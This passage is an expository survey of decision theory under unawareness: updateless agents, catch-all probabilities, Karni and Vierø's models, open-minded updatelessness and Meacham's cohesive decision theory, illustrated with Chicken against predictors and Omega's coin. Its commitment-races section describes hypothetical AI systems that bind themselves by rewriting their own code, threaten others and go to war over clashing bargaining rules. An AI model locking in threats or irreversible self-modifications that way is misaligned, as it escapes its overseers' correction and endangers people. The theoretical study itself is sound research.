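Demski accepted the parallel but thought that updateless agents were much worse off. An updating agent can lower its probability for the god if the evidence counts against it, and its designers can correct its estimates of how valuable different actions are. Neither remedy changes the prior weight of Lizard World, and an updateless agent relies only on that weight. A preference for simplicity doesn't reliably help either. The lizards might reward behavior in many worlds at once, and then their program doesn't need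 extra digits to single out Earth. However, Demski noted that if there is a limit to how much the agent can value anything, and the reward is spread over many worlds, less of it can depend on the agent's conduct on Earth, unless the lizards reward only agents that refuse everywhere.

Another commenter suggested that opposed lizard worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards refusing there could be one that rewards paying. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that everything would cancel. Large rewards cancel only if they are balanced very closely. If both kinds of lizard offer $1 billion, and the kind that rewards refusing is more probable by one in 100,000, the difference is worth $10,000, which outweighs the $4,950. His revised claim was that a broad prior not designed with this problem in mind will probably lead to many situations in which remote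 possibilities influence the agent more than what it knows about its own world. This claim is more modest and more plausible, though nobody has shown how common such situations would be.

Demski also suggests that an agent could keep a broad prior without giving in to the lizards by choosing its policy as if the different possibilities were bargaining with one another. Suppose Omega will come five times, always using the same coin toss, and the agent has $500. Expected value favors paying every time. A standard bargaining rule instead maximizes the product of what the agent ends up with on heads and on tails. This rule favors paying twice, which gives $20,500 × $300, or 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying five times gives zero because the agent is broke on tails. Such a rule limits how much the agent gives up in one possibility to gain in another, so it might concede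 little to Lizard World. Demski leaves open whether this idea can become a proper theory.

He thinks that if an updateless agent's prior is too broad, the agent will make sacrifices for worlds its designers don't believe in, and if the prior is too well informed, the agent will turn down bargains they would endorse. The designers can't write down a prior that avoids both problems, so he wants the agent to learn which prior is right. A narrower prior would exclude the lizards, but it would also exclude possibilities that turn out to be real, as Anna's did.

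## How can an agent plan for possibilities it cannot name?

An agent that can't have a complete prior may still know that its prior is incomplete. Suppose Anna begins to suspect that her friend didn't teach her all the rules of chess. She still can't plan a reply to an en passant capture, but she could refuse to bet on the game or ask to see a rulebook first. These precautions have downsides, so she needs some idea of how likely an unknown rule is to matter and how much harm it could do.

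### A consequence called "none of the above"

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their earlier model to agents like this. They add a consequence, x, to the list of known ones. It means "none of the above" and may stand for one undiscovered consequence, many, or none. In their example, a patient chooses between a drug that people have taken for years and a new drug that did better in trials. Each drug may succeed, fail, or have an effect that nobody has described yet (x), so there are 3² = 9 states. In four of them, each drug either succeeds or fails, and in the other five, at least one drug leads to x.

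The patient gives each state a probability and gives x a utility, which reflects whether she regards the unknown with fear or excitement. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds with probability 60% and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds with probability 70%, fails with probability 20% and leads to x with probability 10%. The old drug is then worth 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1 × u(x), so the patient should take the old drug if u(x) is below −1, which means that x is further below failure than success is above it.

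Such a patient would still rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one. Karni and Vierø point out that taking the old drug while betting on the new one would show an observer that she has unknown effects in mind. If she considered only the four familiar states, betting on a drug's success and taking the drug would be equivalent, and she would prefer the new drug in both cases.

Karni and Vierø only allow bets that somebody could settle afterwards. People can bet that an unlisted consequence, x, will turn up. They can also promise to deliver whatever turns up, but only in states where something does. Nobody can promise x for certain, because there may be nothing new to deliver. Karni and Vierø therefore don't simply add x to a standard expected utility model, which would require the agent to rank receiving x for certain against everything else.

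### A binding option against a flexible one

The same method applies to commitments. In the following illustration, a binding option pays 10 if one of the listed possibilities is true and −40 if the catch-all is true. A flexible option pays 7 and 0. If p is the probability of the catch-all, the binding option is better when

10(1 − p) − 40p > 7(1 − p), which simplifies to 3 > 43p, or p < 3/43 ≈ 7%.

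| Probability of the catch-all | Binding option | Flexible option |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 6.93 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 6.65 |
| 10% | 5 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 0 | 5.6 |

Binding gains 3 if the agent's list is complete and loses 40 if it isn't, so it has positive expected value only if the probability that the list is incomplete is below 3/43, or about 7%. If the loss were 400, this threshold would fall to 3/403, or about 0.7%, so the agent needs to know the size of the loss as well as its probability.

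Karni and Vierø's model as it stands can't represent this example, because it gives x the same utility whichever act leads to it. If both options were equally likely to lead to x, the terms for x would cancel and the binding option would win however likely x was, short of certainty. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø 2022) removes this restriction, so an agent can expect pleasant surprises from one act and nasty ones from another. Vierø mentions sildenafil, whose unexpected side effect in clinical trials led to its main use, as Viagra. The change suits commitments, since the same surprise can do more damage to an agent that can't adapt. But it also makes the agent's expectations harder to check. Outsiders can verify that something unlisted has happened, but not that it was the kind of surprise the agent had feared, so nobody can bet on which kind it will be.

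### Planning over many periods

An agent that expects one surprise can expect more later, and each may change what it can anticipate next. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) represents this as a tree that gains new branches with each discovery. With two acts and one known consequence, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. If nothing new could be discovered, four branches at each step would give only 64 histories after three.

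Vierø keeps this manageable by assuming that the agent treats alike all the consequences it can't yet describe, whenever it might discover them, and that its attitude to the unknown never changes. The agent may revise how likely it thinks discoveries are, but a terrible surprise doesn't lead it to expect worse surprises in future. Vierø calls this second assumption perhaps the most controversial of her axioms. She defends it by arguing that the agent knows nothing about how good or bad undiscovered consequences tend to be. That is reasonable before the first surprise, but after twenty bad ones the agent has some evidence about this, and it would be odd to learn from the number of surprises but ignore how bad they were.

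Vierø applies the model to the price of an asset, such as a business that makes plastic for water bottles. Someone might invent a new use for the plastic or find that it is toxic. Investors can't list these events in advance, but they can expect that something like them may happen. When it does, they revise their expectations of later dividends too, so prices fluctuate more than they would if their awareness never grew.

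Steele and Stefánsson defend the general idea behind such models. An agent can't predict what it will become aware of, but it can predict that its awareness will grow, and it can learn when this is more likely. Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposed way of reducing climate change. Even its proponents admit that science can't yet predict what it would do on a global scale. A planner who can't name the unforeseen effects can still judge that they are more likely than with a familiar technology, and can allow for them in the decision. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the effects of anticipating awareness growth, unlike the effects of the growth itself, are quite predictable and can be handled without departing much from Bayesian theory. They also defend Awareness Reflection, the principle that an agent's present beliefs should agree with the beliefs it expects to have later,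 even when it expects its awareness to grow.

### Where the probability could come from

The obvious way to estimate the chance of a surprise is from the agent's own record. Suppose it has made 20 similar commitments and something it hadn't thought of upset one of them. The observed rate is 5%, which favors the binding option. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case with a surprise and one without, which gives 2/22, or 9%, and favors the flexible option. With 10 surprises in 200 commitments, the two methods would give 5% and 5.4%, and both would favor binding. So when an agent's record is short, its decision may depend on which statistical method it uses.

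Statisticians have a similar problem when they sample animals and want to estimate the chance that the next one belongs to an unknown species. Karni and Vierø cite Sandy Zabell, who describes a method for this that Augustus De Morgan anticipated in the nineteenth century. An agent also has to judge which past commitments resemble the new one, whereas an animal either belongs to a known species or doesn't. The agent may also have failed to notice some past surprises. If the new commitment is meant to last much longer than any before it, the rate of past surprises is probably too low an estimate.

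Grant and Quiggin also rely on induction. In their work on games, as Vierø describes it, players can infer from experience that they are probably unaware of parts of the game, and that certain moves tend to lead to unforeseen results. This can support the belief that something is missing without assigning it a probability. In a later model of theirs, which Karni and Vierø summarize, the agent assigns no probability to surprises. It ranks every act open to good surprises above every act open to none, and ranks both kinds above every act open to bad surprises. The agent would therefore prefer any option free of surprises to a binding option open to bad ones, however rare the bad surprises were. This seems too cautious, because almost any worthwhile commitment could go wrong in some unforeseen way.

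If the agent has no basis for a single probability, it can use a range. In the example above, as the probability rises from 2% to 20%, the value of the binding option falls from 9 to 0 and that of the flexible option from 6.9 to 5.6. Neither option is better across the whole range. An agent that dislikes ignorance would choose the flexible option because its worst case is better. *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2011) gives a precise account of this *ignorance aversion* for agents who know they are unaware of something and whose beliefs don't reduce to one probability. The model helps the agent choose, but the agent still has to decide how much to dislike ignorance.

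A catch-all's probability is also hard to update on evidence. To conditionalize on evidence E, an agent needs to know how probable E would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose a driver hears a strange noise from the engine. She may know how often a loose belt makes that noise, but she can't say how often causes she has never thought of would make it. If the noise fits none of the causes on her list, that suggests the list is incomplete, but she still doesn't know how much to raise the catch-all's probability.

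After a discovery, the catch-all may deserve less probability or more. Explorers who found new regions of the Earth had fewer left to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up questions that biologists hadn't known to ask. Karni and Vierø allow for both. Their agent keeps the ratios among the states it could already describe fully, in line with reverse Bayesianism, and also the ratios among the states that involved the catch-all. But their theory doesn't fix the total probability of the states that involve the new catch-all. Suppose an agent gives the catch-all 6%, then discovers a possibility within it that is harmless to either option and deserves 3%. If the agent lowers the catch-all to 3%, binding remains the better option. If the agent realizes from the discovery how little it knew and raises the catch-all to 9%, the flexible option is better, even though the possibility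 it discovered is harmless.

### When the unknown outweighs everything else

Most agents care chiefly about consequences they can describe, but impartial altruists want to do what is best for everyone over the whole future, and they can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, they need some reason to expect better total consequences from it. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that their intuitions about overall consequences aren't precise enough to provide one. He replaces expected value with an imprecise measure, *unawareness-inclusive expected value*, and argues that it can't rank the altruists' options. In the earlier example, suppose the catch-all has a probability of 10% and the binding option could be worth anything from −40 to 40 in that case. The binding option is then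 worth between 5 and 13 overall. The flexible option's 6.3 lies inside that range, so either option could be better. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism gives no grounds for preferring any act to another, although other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

One reply is that unknown benefits and harms should cancel out in expectation if nobody knows which are larger. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which are larger is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced, and he seems right. Critics also object that everyday decisions have unforeseen consequences, yet nobody thinks we are clueless about those decisions. He answers that everyday comparisons depend much less on arbitrary choices about how to fill the gaps in what we know. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques, which drew 76 essays, according to Aldred and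 Tremlett (2026), in *Results*. Elliott Thornley won, and Magnus Vinding shared second place. One entry argued that some benefits tend to persist, since a child who learns to read can go on to learn other things, so an act that does more good in the near term may well do more good overall. This reply is promising because it gives a reason to expect unknown benefits to outweigh unknown harms, but people also use knowledge to do harm, so someone would have to show that the reason is strong enough. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is weak evidence about who is right.

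### After the surprise arrives

A catch-all can give an agent with more limited aims a good reason to delay a commitment or to give something up for flexibility. It can also support a clause requiring the agent to stop and think if anything unlisted happens, much as some contracts provide for unforeseen events. But the clause can't specify what the agent should then conclude.

Suppose an agent gave the catch-all 5% and took the binding option because its expected value was 7.5, against 6.65 for the flexible one. It then conceives of a specific hypothesis, H, under which binding yields −40 and flexibility yields 0. On reflection, it thinks it should have given H a probability of 15% from the start. With that probability, and leaving aside anything still unlisted, binding was worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5, and flexibility 0.85 × 7 = 5.95. The 15% isn't necessarily too high just because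 it exceeds the original 5%, which was a rough allowance for whatever the agent had missed. The catch-all's payoff of −40 for binding was also a guess, and a different hypothesis might have made binding look even better than before.

Vierø's agent makes plans that are consistent looking forward but not always looking back. When its awareness grows, it may change its plan and still judge that the old one was right given what it was aware of at the time. It can hold both views because it was always free to change the plan. An updateless agent treats its policy as binding, so it has to decide whether to act on the calculation it made without H or the one that includes H.

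## What does open-minded updatelessness tell an agent to do?

In 2023, Macé and colleagues argued that an updateless agent in this position should act on the calculation that includes H. They called this *open-minded updatelessness*, after "open-minded Bayesianism", Wenmackers and Romeijn's theory of belief under unawareness. They assumed that the agent was already updateless and asked which prior it should use after thinking of something new.

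### The race to commit

Unawareness would do less harm if agents always thought carefully before committing. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why they might not. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash, so each driver wants to do it first.

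Kokotajlo thinks that agents who care only about the expected consequences of their actions will often face this temptation. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they will give in to credible threats themselves, so an agent that commits early can control one that commits late. Committing early here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, and has little to do with clock time. Even working out what the other agent will do can be risky, because an agent may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. It therefore has a reason to commit before thinking.

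Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents may face the same pressure to do it early. Their commitments may then clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains from a deal. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demands intolerable, and they go to war. DiGiovanni gives a simpler case in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk. Two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before either can see that the other has done the same.

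Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to see the disaster coming might rush into such commitments, because they would all benefit from learning more first but each benefits individually from committing sooner. He admits that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, who usually have reputations to protect and can't easily bind themselves for life. An AI system, though, might be able to bind itself by changing its own code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one. But when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he'd had no way to make the resolution binding.

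Macé and colleagues are concerned that an early commitment can go wrong because of a gap in the agent's prior. For instance, the other party may hold an idea of fairness that the agent has never conceived of. In Kokotajlo's example, an agent that had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution couldn't have made allowances for it.

### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A *closed-mindedly updateless* agent keeps to its original policy even when its awareness grows. This consistency is usually considered a virtue, but it means the agent can't benefit from discovering that its policy left something out.

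A closed-minded agent's policy may also stop making sense. Suppose Anna has decided that if her opponent puts her king in check, she will castle, moving the king two squares and bringing the rook to its other side. She then learns that a king in check may not castle. Her policy requires an illegal move and contains no alternative. Macé and colleagues don't think this is a very serious problem, because a closed-minded agent could become open-minded in such cases or follow whichever possible policy is closest to the original. But the second option requires a definition of "closest". Moving her king one square towards the rook looks more like Anna's original move, but blocking the check and castling a move later may serve its purpose better.

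An open-minded agent revises its prior instead. Let *time 0* be the point from whose perspective the agent decided to become updateless. An agent has *open-minded priors* if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the prior that it now thinks it should have had at time 0 over everything it is now aware of. The definition allows the agent to use any principles for working out what that prior is.

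Macé and colleagues then define *ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness*, or EA-OMU. ("Ex ante" means "beforehand".) An agent satisfies it up to some point in its history if, each time its awareness grew, it had open-minded priors and began to follow the best available policy, as judged from time 0. The value of a policy σ is

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) × u(o), summing over the possible outcomes o,

where u(o) is the utility of the outcome and p(σ → o) is its probability, by the open-minded prior, supposing that the agent follows σ. How to interpret "supposing" depends on the underlying decision theory. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the policy. Functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a calculation that others may also be running, asks what would happen if that calculation had a different output. EA-OMU is compatible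 with either.

A policy is *available* if it agrees with everything the agent has done so far. Suppose Anna has already moved her pawn two squares when she learns about en passant. The best policy by her open-minded prior may have been to leave the pawn where it was, but she can no longer follow it. She has to choose the best of the policies that include the move she made.

This requirement limits which policies the agent can choose, but not which possible worlds it takes into account. An agent that has seen Omega's coin land tails still gives heads its original probability when comparing policies.

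### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which a driver called Alice faces a predictor. The predictor first works out Alice's whole policy without error. It then either swerves or dares (drives straight on), whichever is best for itself given that policy. Alice sees its move before making her own.

Alice does best if she dares and the predictor swerves, which gives her 0. She gets slightly less than 0 if both swerve, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

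If Alice would swerve on seeing the predictor dare, the predictor knows this, so it dares and she gets −1. If she would dare instead, the predictor knows that daring would mean a crash, so it swerves and she gets 0. Being willing to crash is therefore worth 1 to her, and she never actually has to crash. She can't get this benefit by choosing her move only after seeing the predictor's, because once the predictor has dared, she is choosing between −10 and −1 and will swerve.

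Now suppose Alice also knows of a second type of predictor, which dares no matter what her policy is. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy" and the first type "normal". Alice can't tell in advance which type she is facing.

| Alice's policy | What a normal predictor does | Payoff against a normal predictor | Payoff against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | swerves | 0 | −10 |
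| Dare only if the predictor swerves | dares | −1 | −1 |
| Always swerve | dares | −1 | −1 |
| Swerve only if the predictor swerves | swerves | slightly below 0 | −10 |

Alice's choice comes down to what she will do if the predictor dares. Let p be her prior probability that it is crazy. Then

value of always daring = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p, and value of swerving if it dares = −1.

Daring is better than swerving if p is below 1/10 and worse if p is above it, because a crash is ten times as bad as giving way. If a crash were 100 times as bad, the threshold would be 1/100.

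If p is 5%, the best policy is to dare, with a value of −0.5. If the predictor then dares too, Alice can infer that it is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved, but her policy still requires her to crash into it. An updateless agent accepts this loss for the same reason that it pays Omega.

### When the crazy type never occurred to her

In the final version of the game, Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. As far as she knows, every predictor is normal and will swerve if she always dares, so she adopts a policy of always daring and expects a payoff of 0. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy. Macé and colleagues assume she has this idea, but they mention that she might instead have suspected that the predictor had swerved and her senses were deceiving her. If she took that idea seriously, daring would look safer, so her decision depends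 on which new hypothesis comes to mind.

To describe her policy now, one has to keep track of what she is aware of as well as what she has seen. This gives three possible histories:

1. The predictor has swerved, and Alice is aware only of the normal type.
2. The predictor has dared, and Alice is aware only of the normal type.
3. The predictor has dared, and Alice is aware of both types.

The second history figures in her original plan but never actually happens, because seeing the predictor dare always makes her aware of the crazy type. The third is the one she really reaches, and she couldn't have planned for it. (The model is one of the games with several trees that Heifetz and his colleagues developed. Alice starts with the poorer tree in mind, and seeing the predictor dare gives her the richer one.)

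A closed-minded Alice treats the third history as if it were the second, and dares. An open-minded Alice sets a new prior. She hasn't moved yet, so she can still follow either policy, and she chooses between them with the same calculation as before. The table compares her with an Alice who updates on what she has seen and then picks the best move.

| | Open-minded prior of 5% for the crazy type | Open-minded prior of 50% for the crazy type |
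|---|---|---|
| Value of daring, judged from time 0 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Value of swerving, judged from time 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded Alice | dares | dares |
| Open-minded Alice | dares | swerves |
| Updating Alice | swerves | swerves |

The 5% or 50% is the probability she thinks she should have given the crazy type before the game. She mustn't raise it after seeing the predictor dare, because that is evidence and doesn't belong in her prior. An open-minded Alice with a prior of 5% dares, even though she can infer that a predictor who dares against that policy must be crazy. Becoming aware of a danger therefore releases an agent from its commitment only if the danger would have changed the commitment the agent wanted to make.

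Macé and colleagues concede that a crazy predictor may be rather unlikely in this game, but they think more plausible versions exist in real bargaining. The other party might refuse on principle to accept less than what it considers a fair share, or evolution might have given it a taste for conflict. In either case, it would behave like a crazy predictor without being irrational.

### Deferring to a more aware self

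The case for EA-OMU starts from one of the main reasons for being updateless, which is to follow the policy that was best from the outset. Alice's original policy was best only given the possibilities she had thought of. If she had been aware of the possibility of crazy predictors and given them a prior of 50%, she would have planned to swerve. By swerving now, she does what a fully aware Alice would have done. Macé and colleagues described this as a form of deference, in which an agent making a commitment recognizes that it is not aware of everything and defers to a later, more aware version of itself.

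Open-minded updatelessness has also been proposed as a partial answer to commitment races. An agent that expects to be held to its first policy has reason to fear that further thought will come too late to help, or will only put it at a disadvantage. An open-minded agent can become updateless early and keep looking for possibilities it has missed, because it will judge its policy by the improved prior.

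Macé and colleagues think Alice should have included a catch-all from the start, which might have kept her from committing to dare. But a catch-all doesn't settle what she should do once she has a specific type of predictor in mind, and the closed-minded and open-minded policies differ only after that point.

A more serious objection is that a commitment is valuable because the agent can't take it back. If Alice is prepared to swerve, a normal predictor will foresee this and dare, and she will get −1 against it instead of 0. Macé and colleagues accept this loss, though they also define a variant of their proposal that avoids it. They point out that Alice would have faced the same loss if she had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them the same prior, so her unawareness hasn't made her worse off.

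This is a good reply if the new prior is sensible, but EA-OMU ensures only that Alice acts on her considered view of what her prior should have been, not that this view is sensible. Suppose, with invented figures, that only 2% of predictors are crazy, but the idea alarms Alice and she sets her prior at 50%. She will swerve and lose 1 in every game, whereas she would have lost 0.2 on average by always daring. If half of all predictors really are crazy, an Alice who closed-mindedly goes on daring loses 5 per game on average instead of 1. Closed-mindedness is the larger mistake in this example, but it might not be with a milder crash or a less accurate prior.

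### Would an open-minded agent stay open-minded?

An agent that satisfies EA-OMU today may not do so tomorrow, because it might decide to fix its current policy for good and become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want this only if at least one of three conditions held. Open-mindedness might take more computation. The agent might expect open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse. Or others might treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently, for instance because they find a fixed policy easier to simulate and so take it more seriously as a commitment.

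A later result helps explain these conditions, although it does not deal with awareness growth. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an updateless agent would want to rewrite itself. If an agent chooses its whole policy at once, then for any policy that involves rewriting some of its own future behavior, another policy leads to the same outward behavior without any rewriting. If the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behavior, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

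That "if" excludes two of the conditions that Macé and colleagues list. When an agent uses up resources on extra computation, or others treat it differently because of how it thinks, its payoff depends on more than its behavior. The theorem doesn't cover the remaining condition, a change in the agent's beliefs or preferences, because the agent evaluates every policy by a single fixed prior. An open-minded agent's prior may change, and the argument from deference is persuasive only if the agent expects its later prior to be better, rather than merely different.

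Demski and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on an agent's first prior. An agent with limited computing power may begin with almost arbitrary beliefs because it has had no time to make them coherent. Such an agent probably should not do whatever it would have committed to at that stage, even if it had been aware of every relevant possibility.

Macé and colleagues have a similar worry. They think an agent should plausibly be able to revisit its commitments when it discovers better principles for setting priors, as well as when it discovers new hypotheses. They leave to later work how an agent should handle discoveries about priors, whether it should be equally open-minded about its values, and how to extend the proposal to logical and mathematical questions. They hope the work will eventually produce concrete advice for people who oversee AI systems, though they do not offer any themselves.

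Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that a fully satisfactory version of updatelessness exists or that it would do much to improve bargaining between advanced AI systems. Soto, who had discussed open-minded updatelessness with researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, sees it as a way of choosing better partial commitments, but doesn't think it removes the conflict between learning more and keeping the strategic benefits of a commitment.

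The term has also acquired a broader meaning. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes that an agent should learn which prior is right. He imagines designers who have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates but can't tell which is theirs. A policy that compromises between the two would be catastrophic by the standards of the right one. He thinks people are in much the same position with their own priors.

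The difference matters if Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. An agent that revises its prior only when it thinks of new possibilities or better principles will keep paying, because the result of the toss is neither. Demski considers, without fully endorsing it, a rule under which the agent updates its prior on every piece of evidence after some delay. An agent that followed this rule would pay for a while and then stop.

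## Which prior would the agent have held had it been aware?

Whether an open-minded Alice swerves depends on the probability she should have given crazy predictors before the game. She can't recall this probability, because she had never thought of such predictors. She has to reconstruct it, which can mean more than one thing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice used to be easily frightened, and would have given crazy predictors 80% if somebody had mentioned them before the game. This would have violated her standard at the time, which was to give every hypothesis on her list the same probability, and so to give crazy predictors 50%. She now prefers estimates based on how predictors come into existence, and by this standard she should have given them 5%. Her threshold for swerving is 10%, so she should swerve if the relevant prior is 80% or 50%, and dare if it is 5%.

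The proposal by Macé and colleagues requires the 5%, because the agent judges by its present standards what its prior should have been. Their argument from deference also depends on this, since Alice has no reason to defer to a panic she never had. Holding her to her old standards would be more defensible, since she did accept them, and would give her less freedom to choose a convenient number. But she would then crash or swerve because of a rule she now thinks is mistaken.

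### Acting on an estimated starting point

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, described a rule close to open-minded updatelessness, although he didn't discuss growing awareness there. He was responding to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had considered agents that can't bind themselves. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10 for her. She does better by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9.

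Arntzenius and his colleagues blame Eve's bad result on her inability to commit herself to stopping, not on standard decision theory. Meacham replies that this shows only that she would do better in a different situation. If another rule would help her in her actual situation, her bad result still counts against standard decision theory.

The rule he offers, *cohesive decision theory*, tells an agent to act on the plan she would have bound herself to at the start. In one version, she doesn't have to know what her initial credences were. She averages over the possibilities:

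value of a plan = Σ cr(i) × EU_i(plan), summing over the candidate initial credences i,

where cr(i) is her present credence that i was her starting point, and EU_i(plan) is the plan's expected utility by those credences. For example, suppose Alice is 70% confident that her prior for crazy predictors should have been 5%, and 30% confident that it should have been 50%. Daring is then worth 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × (−5) = −1.85, and swerving is worth −1. She should swerve, although she thinks the right prior probably favored daring.

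Meacham considers three meanings of "initial credences". They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to give these a special role. They could be her *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, which he finds more attractive. Or they could be the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. Alice's actual first credences don't help her, because they contain no value for crazy predictors. Ur-priors could include one, but they leave out all evidence, while Macé and colleagues allow Alice to use whatever she already knows about drivers at time 0.

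Meacham argues that what such an agent learns still affects her actions, because a plan specifies what to do in light of each thing she might learn. He offered the rule mainly as a counterexample, and he admits that it has strange results. For example, an alcoholic who follows it would go to a bar because the best plan is to go and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she is there.

### When the standards change

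Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, examines the view that a person's credences at any time should equal her ur-priors conditional on her evidence at that time. When she discovers a new theory, we could say that she had made an error and should now correct it, or that the discovery changes her ur-priors. Meacham notes that the second option doesn't imply that she was irrational before, which seems the fairer description of someone who hadn't thought of a theory.

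Ur-priors might also change without any discovery. Suppose two theories fit all the evidence, but one is simpler and the other unifies more phenomena. Someone who comes to care more about unification may reasonably become more confident in the more unifying theory. Conditionalization forbids this because she has learned nothing new, but a rule based on ur-priors can permit it.

An updateless agent could change its policy for the same reason. This exposes a gap in the definition of open-minded priors, under which the agent revises its prior only when its awareness grows. Suppose Alice gives up her rule of equal probabilities on Monday but thinks of no new hypothesis. Her prior for crazy predictors stays at 50%. On Tuesday she thinks of a third type of predictor, which happens to be very rare, and has to set her whole prior again by her current standards. Her probability for crazy predictors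 drops to 5% and she switches from swerving to daring, although the third type gives her no reason to. It would make more sense to let the agent revise its prior when its standards improve, even if its awareness hasn't grown, as Macé and colleagues also suggest. The drawback is that the agent's commitments would then last only as long as its views on how to set a prior.

Meacham also gives a reason not to ask what the agent would in fact have believed. Some philosophers say that a known fact supports a theory if someone who didn't know it would have become more confident in the theory on learning it. He objects that we can imagine a person without the knowledge in several ways, and that the answer may depend on which we choose. Similarly, Alice might have heard of crazy predictors from a horror story or from a table of accident statistics, and her credence would have depended on which.

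### Ten heads and a new hypothesis

When an agent reconstructs its prior, it also has to leave out what it has observed since time 0. In the following illustration, an agent sees a coin land heads ten times in a row, and it then occurs to the agent for the first time that a coin could have two heads. It decides that it should have given this a probability of 0.1, leaving 0.9 for a fair coin. Ten heads were certain with a two-headed coin and had a chance of 1 in 1,024 with a fair one, so if the agent counts the tosses,

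P(two-headed | ten heads) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,024) ≈ 0.99.

If the agent only has to bet on the eleventh toss, it bets as if the probability were 0.99, whether or not it is updateless. The 0.1 matters to an updateless agent when its behavior after ten heads affects what it gets in other cases.

Suppose it was Omega who tossed the coin, and Omega now asks for $100. If any toss had landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $20, but only if the agent was one that would pay after ten heads. With a fair coin, the policy of paying is worth $20 × 1,023/1,024 − $100/1,024, or $19.88. With a two-headed coin, it is worth −$100. If q is the prior probability of a two-headed coin,

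value of paying = (1 − q) × $19.88 − q × $100,

and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is the better policy if q is below about 17%.

| Prior for a two-headed coin | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | $19.76 |
| 0.1 | $7.89 |
| 0.5 | −$40.06 |
| 0.99 | −$98.80 |

If the tosses influence the prior, the agent may set its prior at 0.99 instead of 0.1 and refuse to pay, as an agent that conditionalizes would. If it also conditionalizes on the ten heads after they have already raised its prior to 0.99, it counts them twice, and its odds for a two-headed coin rise to more than 100,000 to 1 when they should be about 114 to 1.

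### Open-minded Bayesianism

The danger of counting old evidence twice also arises in Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism (2016), a theory of how an agent should add statistical hypotheses that other people propose. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) describe and test its main versions.

The *vocal* version includes a catch-all whose prior is only a symbol, τ. When somebody suggests that the coin has two heads, the agent gives that hypothesis a prior of 0.1, taken from τ, and leaves τ − 0.1 for whatever else it may be missing. Both τ and a symbol for how well the catch-all predicts the data stay in all the agent's calculations. Sterkenburg and de Heide doubt that τ can limit how much the agent takes from it, since τ is indefinite and there may be no fact about whether it is greater than 0.1.

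The *silent* version drops the catch-all and uses only probabilities that assume one of the listed hypotheses is true. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent gives it any current probability it likes and scales down the others in proportion. In a variant, the agent chooses a prior and then updates on the old evidence, but this adds no constraint. If the agent wants the two-headed coin to have a current probability of 0.1 after ten heads, it can choose a prior of about 1 in 9,000. Wenmackers and Romeijn also proposed a *hybrid*, in which the agent ignores the catch-all between discoveries but takes each new hypothesis's prior from it.

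If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero, her predictions will almost surely converge to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that open-minded Bayesians keep this guarantee if the flow of new hypotheses eventually stops, but can lose it otherwise. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the silent agent already has the true hypothesis on its list. Every so often, forever, somebody proposes a new hypothesis on which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives it a probability of 20% at that point. Each time this happens, the agent's probability for tails is at least 20%, so it never settles at the correct 10%.

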